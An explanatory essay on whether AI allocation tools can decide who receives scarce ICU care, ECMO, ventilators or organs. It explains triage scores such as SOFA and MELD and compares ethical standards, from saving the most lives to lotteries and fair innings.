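# Can AI allocation tools settle who should receive scarce intensive care?

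## Scarce intensive care and what an allocation tool does

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Staff watch each patient around the clock, and machines take over some of the body's work. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps blood out of the body, passes it across a membrane that adds oxygen and removes carbon dioxide, and returns it, so that failing lungs or a failing heart have time to recover. If an organ will not recover, a transplant from a donor may be the only lasting treatment.

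When any of these runs short, someone must decide which patients get it. An allocation tool is software that ranks or selects patients for a scarce treatment. It may use a points score simple enough to add up by hand, or a machine-learning model, which learns to make predictions from the records of many past patients.

Donor organs are always scarce. Surgeons in the United States transplanted 27,573 kidneys in 2025, while more than 90,000 people were still waiting for one, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). Thousands of people on the US organ list die each year while waiting, Newsday (2026) reported.

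Shortages of intensive care come and go, and buying machines does not end them. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law warned in its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) that in a pandemic as severe as that of 1918, the state would lack trained staff to run the ventilators even if it bought enough of them. ECMO needs a specialist team, and few hospitals have one. In Germany, 213 of 1,684 ICUs offered it during the pandemic (*Complete countrywide mortality in COVID patients receiving ECMO in Germany*). Dao, Savulescu and colleagues surveyed 48 ECMO clinicians for *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) and found that a typical unit could support eight patients at once. About half of the clinicians said their unit used less than a fifth of that capacity in a normal month. So in ordinary times, a patient's distance from an ECMO unit may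 be a bigger obstacle than a lack of machines.

ICU beds can run out in a bad winter. During the 2010–11 influenza season, an English hospital devised a triage tool for what *To admit or not to admit?* (Marriott, Turner and colleagues, 2012) called a time of "exceptional bed crisis". COVID-19 brought larger but uneven shortages. None of the 22 hospitals in the American Midwest studied in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* ran out of ventilators or switched to crisis triage between March 2020 and March 2022.

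### Refusal and futility

A doctor who withholds a treatment because it would not work is making a medical judgment about one patient, and that judgment would be the same if the ward were empty. Under scarcity, a patient may be refused a treatment that might well work because it goes to someone else. A practical way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether the patient would get the machine if it were idle.

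Under the New York guidelines, a patient who fails to improve on a ventilator loses it only if another eligible patient is waiting, and otherwise stays on it until the next assessment. An earlier Ontario protocol, which New York's planners drew on, gives a sense of how many refused patients might survive. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*, a review of triage studies, reports that between 27% and 75% of patients who met that protocol's criteria for receiving only palliative care survived, depending on the study.

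ECMO clinicians draw such lines too. The typical respondent to Dao and colleagues' survey would not start ECMO for a patient whose chance of survival was below 25%, though a patient with a 20% chance could still benefit from it. During the pandemic, 53% of respondents would consider stopping ECMO for a current patient with a low chance of survival if the unit was full and a promising new patient was referred, compared with 33% in normal times. The patient's outlook is the same in both situations, but demand for the machine is higher during the pandemic.

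### What a shortage of ECMO cost

Whitney Gannon and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee measured the harm of going without extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). Their paper, *Association between Availability of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and Mortality in Patients* (2022), covers the 240 COVID-19 patients whom hospitals referred to one centre for ECMO between January and August 2021.

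The team first decided who was medically eligible. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious-disease research centre, 26 referrals were never completed, 44 patients did not have severe enough lung injury, 80 had contraindications and 90 qualified. The median age of those 90 was 40. Staff then checked, as a separate step, whether the region had the equipment, people and ICU bed to treat them. It had capacity for 35 patients but not for the other 55. There was no waiting list, because patients can start ECMO only within a short time of going on a ventilator, and those already on ECMO stay on it for long periods.

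Access therefore depended largely on whether capacity was available at the time of referral, when the two groups appeared similar. This makes the study a natural experiment, in which circumstances divided the patients roughly as a randomised trial would. In the group with capacity, 15 of 35 patients died in hospital (43%), compared with 49 of 55 (89%) in the group without. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the hazard ratio was 0.23, meaning that the death rate at any given time was less than a quarter as high where capacity existed. The gap of 46 percentage points equals about one extra survivor for every two patients offered a place, and the senior author, Jonathan Casey, described it the same way in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Study shows young, healthy adults died from COVID-19 due to ECMO shortage* (2022).

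The study compares patients who had an ECMO place with patients who did not. Three of the 35 with a place never started ECMO, and a place also meant transfer to a specialist centre. Gannon told Vanderbilt Health that it was "hard to know how much of the survival effect was from ECMO". That hardly matters for measuring the harm of scarcity, since patients without a place lost both ECMO and the transfer. But the size of the effect depends on strict selection of patients. *Factors Associated with In-Hospital Mortality Among Adults Receiving ECMO* followed every adult treated in Taiwan over a decade, for all conditions, and found that 64% died in hospital.

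Nobody ranked the 90 eligible patients against one another. In effect, patients got a place if one was free when they needed it. This is a way of allocating places, though nobody had argued for it. Casey wanted the country to find a better way to set priorities, closer to the system for donor organs, according to WPLN's *A shortage of high-level life support in Tennessee*.

### Forecast, standard and rule

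A tool that ranked such patients would need three parts. The *forecast* estimates what will happen to each patient. The *standard* is the criterion for a fair distribution, such as saving the most lives. The *rule* applies the standard to the forecasts to produce an order of priority. These parts have different sources and can be wrong independently, though people often speak of "the score" as if it were all three.

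New York's ventilator guidelines show the parts clearly because the procedure fits on a few charts. The forecast comes from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. A clinician gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, heart and circulation, liver, kidneys, brain and blood clotting), for a total of 0 to 24, and a higher total means sicker organs. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* recounts that European intensive care specialists drafted the score at a meeting in Versailles in 1994. They meant it to describe organ failure. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, stress that its designers did not intend it as a prognosis, although high scores are associated with higher mortality.

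The standard is to save the most lives. The Task Force also had to define a life saved, and it chose survival of the acute illness rather than survival years later, though the SOFA score did not require that choice. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) explains that the Task Force did so because judgments about the long term invite personal bias and opinions about a patient's quality of life.

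The rule sorts adults into four colour groups. Patients are blue, and get no ventilator, if they score above 11 or have a condition that will kill them almost immediately even with aggressive treatment. Those who score 8 to 11 are yellow and have intermediate priority, while those with lower scores are red and have the highest. Patients who can manage without a ventilator are green. Staff reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours, and those who have not improved enough can drop to a lower-priority colour.

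Suppose one ventilator is free and three adults need it, with scores of 3, 6 and 10. The patient with a score of 10 waits. The guidelines call for a lottery between the other two, even though a score of 3 suggests a better outlook. A planner who cared only about the number of survivors might pick the patient with the lower score. The Task Force forbade comparisons between patients within a colour. One reason Han and Koch give is that comparing patients can deepen existing biases in health care. The rule therefore involves moral decisions beyond the stated aim.

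The United States allocates livers using a different score, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which combines a few laboratory values, including bilirubin, creatinine and a measure of clotting, into a number from 6 to 40. *Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022), a briefing for the board of the national transplant network, explains how it works. The forecast is the risk that a patient will die within 90 days on the waiting list, and the standard is medical urgency. The rule is to offer a liver to a small group of emergency cases first, then to the patient with the highest score, subject to blood type, distance from the donor hospital and waiting time.

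A high MELD score moves a patient towards the front of the queue for a transplant, while a high SOFA score in New York moves a patient towards the back of the queue for a ventilator. Both scores track the risk of death, although MELD predicts death without a transplant and New York uses SOFA to judge who will survive with a ventilator. Someone who knew only that a patient's risk of death was high therefore could not say which end of the queue that patient belonged to.

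### Tools in use and tools in research

The network adopted MELD in 2002 and since 13 July 2023 has used an updated version that adds the patient's sex and the blood protein albumin, according to *Updates to Medical Urgency Scoring of Liver Transplant Candidates in Effect* from HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees transplants. The United Kingdom has used another formula since 2018 to offer many livers by predicted survival benefit.

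Triage scores for intensive care are mostly kept in reserve. New York's guidelines are voluntary and meant for a severe pandemic. A French protocol uses a patient's earlier health first and then the SOFA score for organ failure. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* tested that protocol retrospectively on the records of COVID-19 patients.

The scores are still changing. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, revised SOFA with data from 3.34 million ICU stays in nine countries. They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counted as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives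 1. The old SOFA reached 0.77 and the new one 0.79, so even the new version ranks about one such pair in five the wrong way round. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* points out that researchers did not yet understand well how individual patients' scores shift between versions. A hospital that adopted SOFA-2 but kept New York's cut-offs could therefore move some patients into another triage colour without anyone deciding to.

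Machine-learning models can forecast better than this. *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* (Beil, Proft and colleagues, 2019) cited one that predicted deaths in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.78 or less for conventional scores. No AI system for prognosis was in routine medical use at that time, but some have since reached the market. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 AI products approved for ICUs, most of which read scans and heart traces or warn of sepsis and falling blood pressure. One, Pacmed Critical, predicts whether a patient will return to the ICU or die within seven days, which is relevant to who can safely give up a bed. None has the stated purpose of choosing who gets a scarce treatment. A few have "triage" in their name or description,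 but they flag urgent findings on scans.

Freyer and colleagues did find resource allocation among the uses that researchers have studied. They also note that purely administrative software usually falls outside medical device law. A hospital could therefore be managing beds with a model that isn't on any list of approved devices. The absence of allocation tools from their list suggests that hospitals aren't using them, but does not prove it.

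### Three meanings of "settle"

Whether AI tools can settle who should receive scarce care depends on what "settle" means, and the word covers at least three tasks.

One is predicting outcomes. Others can check a tool's predictions against what happened to patients and replace a worse model with a better one. The figures for SOFA show plenty of room for improvement.

An allocation tool can also apply an agreed rule consistently. Two tired triage officers might treat the same chart differently, whereas software gives the same output for the same input. But the input still depends on people, and without detailed instructions clinicians could score the same patient differently. This is one reason the revised SOFA includes such instructions, for instance on sedated patients and missing measurements.

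The most ambitious task for an allocation tool is to show which rule is right. Beil and colleagues argued that data from AI models alone cannot resolve disputes over how to act on a probability, including when to commit resources. Part of their argument was that a probability means nothing for a single patient, so there is no objective difference between a predicted mortality of 10% and one of 90%. This fits triage poorly, because triage concerns many patients at once, and among a hundred people the difference is eighty expected deaths. A triage officer therefore has good reason to want the number, but also needs a reason to treat it as New York does, to treat it as the liver system does, or to ignore it and draw lots. New York's Task Force looked for its reasons in ethical argument, clinical evidence and 13 focus groups held around the state in 2011. It is much less clear that a model could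 have supplied those reasons.

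## Rival standards for distributing scarce treatment

Committees were choosing between patients long before AI allocation tools existed. In the 1940s, an American committee gave soldiers priority over civilians for penicillin, then a new drug, based on how well it would work and how soon the men could return to duty. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated the city's few dialysis machines partly by judging each candidate's worth to society. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, describe both cases and then examine eight principles for allocating scarce treatments.

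Persad and colleagues reject the hope that "medical need" could replace such principles, arguing that every medical criterion involves values, even if the forecast behind it is purely biological.

"Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions" (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) evaluates eight principles and concludes that none is enough alone. It calls a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters morally, and flawed if it includes something that doesn't. An insufficient principle can still be part of a larger system, but a flawed one undermines any system that contains it.

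### One bed and four patients

In this invented example, four patients need the one free ICU bed, and the forecasts below are exactly right. Prediction errors therefore can't explain why the standards lead to different choices.

| Patient | Age | Survival with ICU | Survival without | Survival benefit | Years left if they survive | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 50 | 15.0 |
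| B | 60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 22 | 4.4 |
| C | 75 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 10 | 5.5 |
| D | 50 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 25 | 8.5 |

The survival benefit is the chance of survival with the bed minus the chance without it. Multiplying it by the years left gives the life-years the bed is expected to add. For A, this is 0.30 × 50 = 15.

The next table shows who gets the bed under each standard. The third column is the sum of all four patients' survival chances, including the three who don't get the bed. If the bed stayed empty, that sum would be 0.96.

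| Standard | Who gets the bed | Expected survivors among the four | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest survival with ICU | B | 1.16 | 4.4 |
| Largest survival benefit | C | 1.51 | 5.5 |
| Most life-years gained | A | 1.26 | 15.0 |
| Sickest first | D | 1.30 | 8.5 |
| Youngest first | A | 1.26 | 15.0 |
| Lottery | Anyone, with a chance of one in four | 1.31 | 8.4 |
| First come, first served | Whoever arrived first | Depends on arrival | Depends on arrival |
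| Essential workers first | Whoever has such a job | Depends on jobs | Depends on jobs |

Four doctors with identical forecasts could therefore choose four different patients without any of them miscalculating. Giving the bed to B, the patient most likely to survive in it, would do worse than a lottery on both measures, because B would probably live without it.

### Saving the most lives

The rule of saving as many people as possible seems to need little defence. If every life is valuable, saving five is better than saving one, and nobody has to compare the worth of different people. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, derive the rule from utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one expected to produce the most good overall. They argue that a society that departs from utilitarianism should know how many people will suffer or die as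 a result, though they do not claim that the theory is the whole of ethics.

Their main example has one ventilator and two patients: Jason, a 52-year-old businessman, and Alessandro, a 68-year-old doctor with lung disease who caught COVID-19 at work. If Jason has a 90% chance of recovery and Alessandro 10%, treating ten people like Jason saves nine, while treating ten like Alessandro saves one. This arithmetic holds if all of them would die without the ventilator. It fails for patient B because nine of ten such patients would survive in the ICU, but seven would survive outside it, so intensive care saves only two.

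A single decision about one bed is a choice between individual patients, but when treatments need different amounts of time or staff, treating one patient can mean not treating several others. Savulescu and colleagues point out that if Alessandro needs the ventilator for four weeks and four others need it for a week each, the choice is between one life and four. They argue that if ECMO takes three staff to run and a ventilator takes one, ECMO should have lower priority because each ECMO patient would take the staff needed for three ventilator patients. By the same reasoning, patient C could lose the bed if C needed it for four weeks and a queue of patients like A needed it for a week each. Over the month, treating the younger patients would add 1.2 expected survivors, compared with 0.55 for treating C.

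In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denies that such totals matter in themselves. He imagines a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five people who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks for whom they are worse. He argues that each of the five would lose his own life, as David would, and that the deaths of the other four would not make that loss any greater. Nobody would suffer a loss five times as large, just as many people's mild headaches do not add up to one person's migraine.

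If David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek thinks a friend of David's who owned it could likewise give it to him, but that an owner with no ties to any of the six should toss a coin, which gives each person a 50% chance of getting the drug. The coin saves three people on average, while giving the drug to the five would save all five for certain. Taurek accepts this and says he would still toss the coin if there were fifty people instead of five.

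In *Innumerate ethics*, Derek Parfit (1978) questions the step from what David may do to what others may do. He discusses a related case of Taurek's, in which one stranger could lose an arm and another a life. Taurek argues that if the first stranger may save his own arm, a bystander can have no duty to save the other's life instead. Parfit asks whether some difference between the bystander and the first stranger could give the bystander a duty that the stranger lacks. One obvious difference is that the bystander's arm is not at risk. Morality may let people refuse to make a great sacrifice themselves without letting bystanders ignore the larger loss.

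Hospitals don't usually own their beds in the way David owned his drug, and Taurek concedes that this difference matters. He describes a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or a handful of people in the south. The ship belongs to everyone, so the captain should follow a policy that its owners could all have accepted beforehand. If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they can all agree to save the larger group, because that policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue.

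The same test can be applied to the four patients. For someone who did not know which patient they would be, the average chance of survival would be 38% if C got the bed, 33% with a lottery and 29% if B got it. But someone who cared about years of life would prefer a rule that favoured A, which adds an average of 3.75 years per person, compared with 1.4 for C. An agreement in advance may therefore justify maximising a benefit without settling which benefit that should be.

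It also depends on people not knowing whether the policy will favour them. In a variant of the island case, Taurek supposes that most people live permanently in the north. The southerners then know that the policy will work against them, so they have little reason to think it gives them an equal share in the ship. Someone with a chronic lung disease is in much the same position when a hospital announces that it will favour patients with good chances of survival.

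### Counting years of life

A rescued patient may live for 50 years or for six months, but counting lives saved gives both outcomes equal weight. If a year of life is worth having, more years are better than fewer. Savulescu and colleagues therefore conclude that the number of lives saved matters to a utilitarian only because of the length and quality of life that each rescue adds.

Saving the most lives and saving the most years of life can require different choices. Persad and colleagues compare saving one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years with saving three 70-year-olds who would live another 10 years each, for a total of 30. They think it is unclear which choice is right. They object to maximising years mainly because an extra year counts the same whether it goes to someone who has already lived many years or to someone who would otherwise die young.

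Many health economists also adjust years for quality. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. In the British measure that Persad and colleagues cite, a year with moderately impaired mobility counts as 0.85 of a healthy one. But a person who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does. In March 2020 the civil rights office of the US health department warned that hospitals should not deny disabled people care on the basis of "assessments of quality of life".

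Savulescu and colleagues turn their reasoning into a ventilator decision chart that avoids most of this measurement. At the first stage, patients with the best chance of survival and the shortest expected treatment have the highest priority. If there are enough ventilators for everyone with at least a moderate chance of survival, staff can stop there. If the shortage is worse, they also consider whether a patient's expected length and quality of life meet a threshold. The paper's example is at least five years of expected survival with normal quality of life, and the threshold can change with the severity of the shortage.

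Suppose that patients A to D would all need the bed for the same time and could all expect normal quality of life. Patient B would come first at the opening stage. The five-year threshold would exclude nobody, since even C can expect ten years. A strict count of life-years would give the bed to A. The chart departs from the theory on purpose. The authors follow the philosopher Richard Hare, who distinguished quick rules of thumb from the slower reasoning people can do when they have time and the facts. Predicting QALYs for individual patients is complicated and uncertain, and there is no time in an emergency to finish a careful calculation, so a crude threshold may do more good.

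### Sickest first

Emergency departments treat the patients in greatest danger first, and the American system for allocating livers does something similar with its MELD score. Many people feel that an imminent death demands a response, a reaction that ethicists call the rule of rescue. There is also a practical argument for treating the sickest first, because a less ill patient may recover unaided or live long enough to get the next bed. If a second bed will open tomorrow, giving D today's bed and letting B wait could save both.

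In a lasting shortage, patients passed over today cannot count on treatment later. Persad and colleagues give the example of a liver that could go to an acutely ill patient or to someone with a slowly progressing disease who is healthier today. When the second patient's liver eventually fails, that patient may be the worse off of the two, and any organ that saves them then will come at another person's expense. Persad and colleagues therefore consider how ill someone is now an arbitrary basis for choosing, and they classify treating the sickest first as inherently flawed. They add that it rewards manipulation, as when some transplant centres temporarily altered or misrepresented their patients' condition to move them up the list.

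The example shows another weakness. Without the bed, D has a 1% chance of survival and C has a 5% chance. D gets the bed because of this difference of four percentage points, although the bed would raise C's chance of survival by 55 points and D's by only 34.

Persad and colleagues' verdict on urgency seems fair for donor organs, which are always scarce, but too harsh for intensive care. A hospital may lack beds one week and have several free the next. The case for treating the most urgent patients first then depends on how soon beds will become available and whether the patients who wait can survive until then. Persad and colleagues rightly note that patients passed over during a temporary shortage may not get a second chance.

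### Youngest first and the idea of fair innings

The fair-innings argument, named after a player's turn to bat in cricket, holds that everyone should have a reasonable turn at life. A person who dies at 30 has had a much shorter turn than one who dies at 75. On this view the young are the worst-off patients, however ill the others are, because they would die having lived the fewest years. Persad and colleagues describe two versions. Daniel Callahan proposed strict age limits for scarce life-saving treatment, while Alan Williams proposed a system based on how far short of a normal lifespan each person would fall without help.

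In the four-patient example, A is the youngest and would also gain the most life-years, so A gets the bed under both standards. Suppose A had another disease and could expect only 10 more years. The bed would then add 3 life-years for A, the fewest of the four. A planner maximising life-years would choose D, while one following youngest first would still choose A.

Critics call such priority ageist. Persad and colleagues reply that age differs from sex or race because everyone passes through its stages. Norman Daniels similarly argued that prudent people planning their own lives would reserve life-saving treatment for their earlier years, to improve their odds of reaching old age. The reply is most convincing when the same rule applies throughout a person's life, but someone who was 65 when COVID-19 arrived had not benefited at 25 from a rule that hospitals adopted forty years later.

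The British philosopher John Harris gives a reason to resist age priority altogether. In *The Value of Life* (1985), he holds that each person's desire to stay alive "should be regarded as of the same importance" as anyone else's. A 75-year-old and a 30-year-old who both want to live are then on equal terms, however long each has already lived. Persad and colleagues quote this passage in support of lotteries.

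A strict youngest-first rule also puts infants ahead of everyone, and many people think the death of a 20-year-old is worse than that of a two-month-old. Persad and colleagues' complete lives system adjusts for this by giving people between about 15 and 40 the best chances and reducing them towards both ends of life. They reason that adolescents have received years of education and care, and have formed plans that need a full life to carry out. This reasoning relies on more than the unfairness of having had few years, which alone would give the infant the strongest claim.

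In a survey of ECMO clinicians by Dao and colleagues, 40 of 48 respondents reported an upper age limit in normal times, typically 65. Most said age mattered because older patients were less likely to survive, or would live for a shorter time afterwards. They generally did not endorse the "fair innings" view that age matters because older patients have already had more life. A doctor who uses age only as a guide to survival should drop it once a better forecast is available, while one who believes in fair innings would keep it even with a perfect forecast.

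### Equal chances by lottery

John Broome's theory of fairness explains why someone might allocate intensive care by lottery. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* describes fairness in this theory as a matter of people's claims, which are reasons for giving someone a good that are duties owed to that person. Equal claims must be satisfied equally. If two patients have equal claims to one bed, the only perfectly fair outcome is to leave it empty, so that both get the same. But that would waste the bed, and the benefit of treating one patient outweighs the unfairness. Choosing the patient by lottery restores some fairness by giving both an equal chance instead of an equal share.

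In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five. But he says that one should save the five without tossing the coin, because the greater good overrides fairness, so he does not conclude that doctors should always draw lots. Taurek agrees that a coin toss is fair but denies that the five lives add up to a greater good.

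In the four-patient example, an equal lottery yields 1.31 expected survivors, and giving the bed to C yields 1.51. Over many such decisions, the lottery would result in about one more death for every five beds. It would also sometimes give the bed to a patient who could gain four months over one who could gain 40 years. Persad and colleagues call lotteries insufficient because of results like this.

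One response is to restrict who enters the lottery. *Medical Benefit and the Human Lottery* defends random selection among patients whose prognosis reaches a threshold of medical benefit. If the threshold were a survival benefit of 0.30, B would drop out and the other three would have equal chances. Another response is a weighted lottery, which follows from Broome's view that chances should match the strength of claims. If claims grew in proportion to survival benefit, C would have a 40% chance, D 24%, A 22% and B 14%. Broome's theory does not include that assumption, and Piller explains that it leaves open what people have a claim to, which the organiser of a weighted lottery would have to decide before setting the chances. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have stronger claims than the old, but if they have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference.

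Another dispute is over how much a chance is worth to someone who loses. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, objects to weighing the fairness of a draw against the fairness of its result. He argues that a fair result always takes priority, so chances matter only when the possible results are equally fair. On his account, a lottery could not justify passing over a patient with a stronger claim.

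Few people object to a lottery between nearly equal candidates. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that the number of people saved matters, but that the value of tossing a coin can outweigh a small difference, such as that between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001. New York's lottery among patients with the same triage colour fits this view if those patients really are nearly equal candidates. Lotteries are also quick, need little information about the patients and are hard to corrupt.

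### First come, first served

Hospitals often treat patients in order of arrival when nobody has chosen a standard. The American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung and intensive care specialists, defended this approach in 1997 as a "natural lottery". It also spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from a patient already using one, which many doctors consider worse than never providing it.

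The Tennessee ECMO study gives the comparison with a lottery some support, since the patients with and without a place were similar. But all of them had already reached a hospital that knew whom to call. Persad and colleagues judge the principle flawed in practice because queues favour people who are well informed, can travel quickly and do not have to arrange childcare or time off work. Saunders's *The equality of lotteries* (2008) gives a reason to hold an actual draw where a natural lottery may be biased. The article responds to the public outcry over a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England.

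Savulescu and colleagues reject order of arrival as a standard even when the queue is unbiased. They hold that a patient's time of arrival is morally irrelevant, and that doctors should be willing to withdraw treatment from a patient with a poor outlook when a better candidate arrives. This may sound harsher to patients, but it has an advantage for those whose prospects are uncertain. Doctors would have to be stricter about starting treatment if they could never stop it, so allowing withdrawal lets them give such patients a trial.

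### Priority for essential workers

Two arguments support priority for nurses, vaccine makers and others in a similar position. The forward-looking argument is that saving a worker who will save others increases the total number of survivors. The backward-looking argument is that society owes something to people who fell ill while taking risks for everyone else. Utilitarians can use only the forward-looking argument, and Savulescu and colleagues accept priority for critical workers on that basis.

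The argument for prioritizing health workers so that they can return to work is weak in intensive care. Dao and colleagues observe that someone sick enough to need ECMO is unlikely to return to the front line soon. They therefore think the case for prioritizing health workers rests mainly on what those workers deserve or are owed as compensation. Among their respondents, 71% had considered or would consider whether a pandemic patient was a health worker, and 81% of that group thought it ethical to give extra priority to someone infected at work.

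Judgments about usefulness risk becoming judgments about how people live. Seattle's dialysis policy favoured parents and churchgoers, and critics complained that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure", after the American writer known for living alone in the woods. Persad and colleagues would limit priority for future usefulness to certain public health emergencies, and priority for past contributions to irreplaceable people who have made serious sacrifices, such as past organ donors. Even in an emergency, a person's job must be relevant to the shortage. They note that funeral directors might be essential in an influenza pandemic, but not when only ICU beds are scarce.

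### How far pandemic guidance disagreed

According to Dao and colleagues, published recommendations from the first months of COVID-19 mostly converged on maximising medical benefit, understood as saving the most lives and life-years. Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years are separate standards that favour different patients. Under New York's short-term standard, a patient with ten years left and one with fifty have equal priority if their organs are failing to the same degree. A planner who counted life-years would favour the patient with fifty.

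Dao and colleagues compared three documents from 2020 in more detail. The first was guidance from the Extracorporeal Life Support Organization (ELSO), the international body for ECMO. The second was an influential set of recommendations by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The third was an "ethical algorithm" by Julian Savulescu, Marco Vergano and colleagues, which separates essential principles from those that are optional for each country.

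| Question | ELSO | Emanuel and colleagues | Ethical algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes first? | Youngest patients with few or no other illnesses | Patients whose treatment saves the most lives and years | Patients whose treatment saves the most lives, with length and quality of life as optional additions |
| First come, first served? | No rule against it | No | Yes while resources suffice; only an optional principle once they run short |
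| Move treatment to a better candidate? | No discussion | Yes | Yes |
| Health workers? | High priority | Priority | Optional priority |

All three documents give some support to prioritizing younger patients and health workers. They differ most over patients who are already on a machine. ELSO does not address these patients, which left ECMO units without guidance where a full unit most needs it. The comparison is small, and Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson, who helped make it, also co-wrote the algorithm.

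Other groups gave more weight to urgency. In the international proposal *Ethical Criteria for the Admission and Management of Patients in the ICU*, Tambone, Boudreau and other specialists in medicine, ethics and law (2020) prioritize patients by the urgency and severity of their condition. They then ask doctors to consider how effective treatment would be and to seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number, and they forbid triage by age alone. Urgency and benefit conflict for patients C and D, and the proposal leaves doctors to resolve such conflicts case by case.

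Most clinicians in Dao and colleagues' survey agreed that doing the most good overall was the most important principle in their unit's ECMO decisions, and a majority rejected giving every patient an equal chance as the most important principle. Between 54% and 58% said they never considered a patient's social value. With 48 respondents from 19 countries, the survey cannot show what ECMO doctors in general believe. It does show that clinicians can broadly agree on a principle and still disagree about hard cases, since respondents were divided over moving ECMO to a better candidate. None of the guidance that Dao and colleagues reviewed specified how much priority a health worker should have over a patient with a better prognosis.

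## Why forecasts alone do not select a standard

Better forecasts would improve almost any triage rule, but even very accurate forecasts would not show which rule to use. The argument for this has four steps.

1. Rival standards can rank the same patients differently on the same forecasts.
2. A forecast describes what will happen to a patient with or without a treatment. It includes no claim about who ought to get the treatment.
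3. Two people can therefore accept every forecast, hold rival standards and make no mistake about what will happen.
4. So the forecasts alone cannot show which ranking is fair. Anyone who chooses between the rankings has to add a claim about fairness.

Philosophers of science call a related problem underdetermination. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes account for all the known phenomena. Scientists can hope to decide between such hypotheses with a new experiment. More records of which patients survived would improve the forecasts, but rival standards for allocating care would be as compatible with the new forecasts as with the old ones.

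Existing triage guidelines give the same patients different priorities. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) applied two guidelines to 40,439 American ICU admissions of patients who needed a ventilator. New York's guidelines put 8.9% of the admissions in the lowest priority group, and a guideline by Douglas White and Bernard Lo put 4.3% there. Only 655 admissions were in the lowest group under both guidelines, about one in seven of those placed there by at least one.

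Part of this disagreement comes from the standards. *Clarification of Triage Scoring Criteria* (2021), a correction to the study, explains that the criteria taken from White and Lo are based on saving both lives and life-years, unlike New York's short-term standard. They count severe chronic diseases against a patient. Guidelines also differ in their cut-offs. *Winning the Lottery*, a comparison of six American protocols that all use the SOFA score, notes that a Maryland protocol sets its cut-off for a poor prognosis at 14, compared with New York's 11. A patient with a score of 13 is above New York's cut-off but below Maryland's.

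### Perfect forecasts

The invented example of four patients and one bed assumed exact probabilities. Suppose instead that a triage officer knew for certain who would live, and for how long, with and without the bed. Few people would give the bed to patients who would survive without it or die even with it, which leaves the patients it would save.

If forecasts were certain and several patients would each survive with the last bed and die without it, giving it to any one of them would save one life. The rule to save the most lives would then favor a patient only if they needed the bed for less time, which would free it for someone else. Otherwise the triage officer would have to choose by years of life, age, occupation, order of arrival or lot, so certainty would leave more of the decision to principles that people disagree about.

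No hospital could forecast from its records alone how each patient would fare with and without an intensive care bed. Manski distinguishes imprecision, which a larger sample reduces, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. Triage has an identification problem because each past patient either got a bed or did not, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

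Suppose that 80 of 100 similar patients got a bed and 48 of them survived, while 20 went without and 4 survived. If all 100 had got a bed, between 48 and 68 would have survived, because nobody knows how the other 20 would have fared. If none had, between 4 and 84 would have survived. Giving all of them a bed rather than none could therefore have raised survival by as much as 64 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 36. A million records in the same proportions would give the same range. Researchers can narrow it only by adding assumptions, such as that chance alone decided which of these similar patients got a bed, so even the factual side of an allocation decision can stay partly open.

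### From "is" to "ought"

The gap between a forecast and a standard is an example of a problem that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume complained that writers on morality move without notice from statements joined by "is" to statements joined by "ought", a deduction he found "altogether inconceivable".

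A triage officer might reason that one patient ought to have a bed because it would raise that patient's chance of survival more than anyone else's. This follows only if beds ought to go to whoever gains the most, a premise that is easy to overlook because it sounds like part of medicine. If everyone who could benefit ought to have an equal chance instead, the same forecast leads to a lottery.

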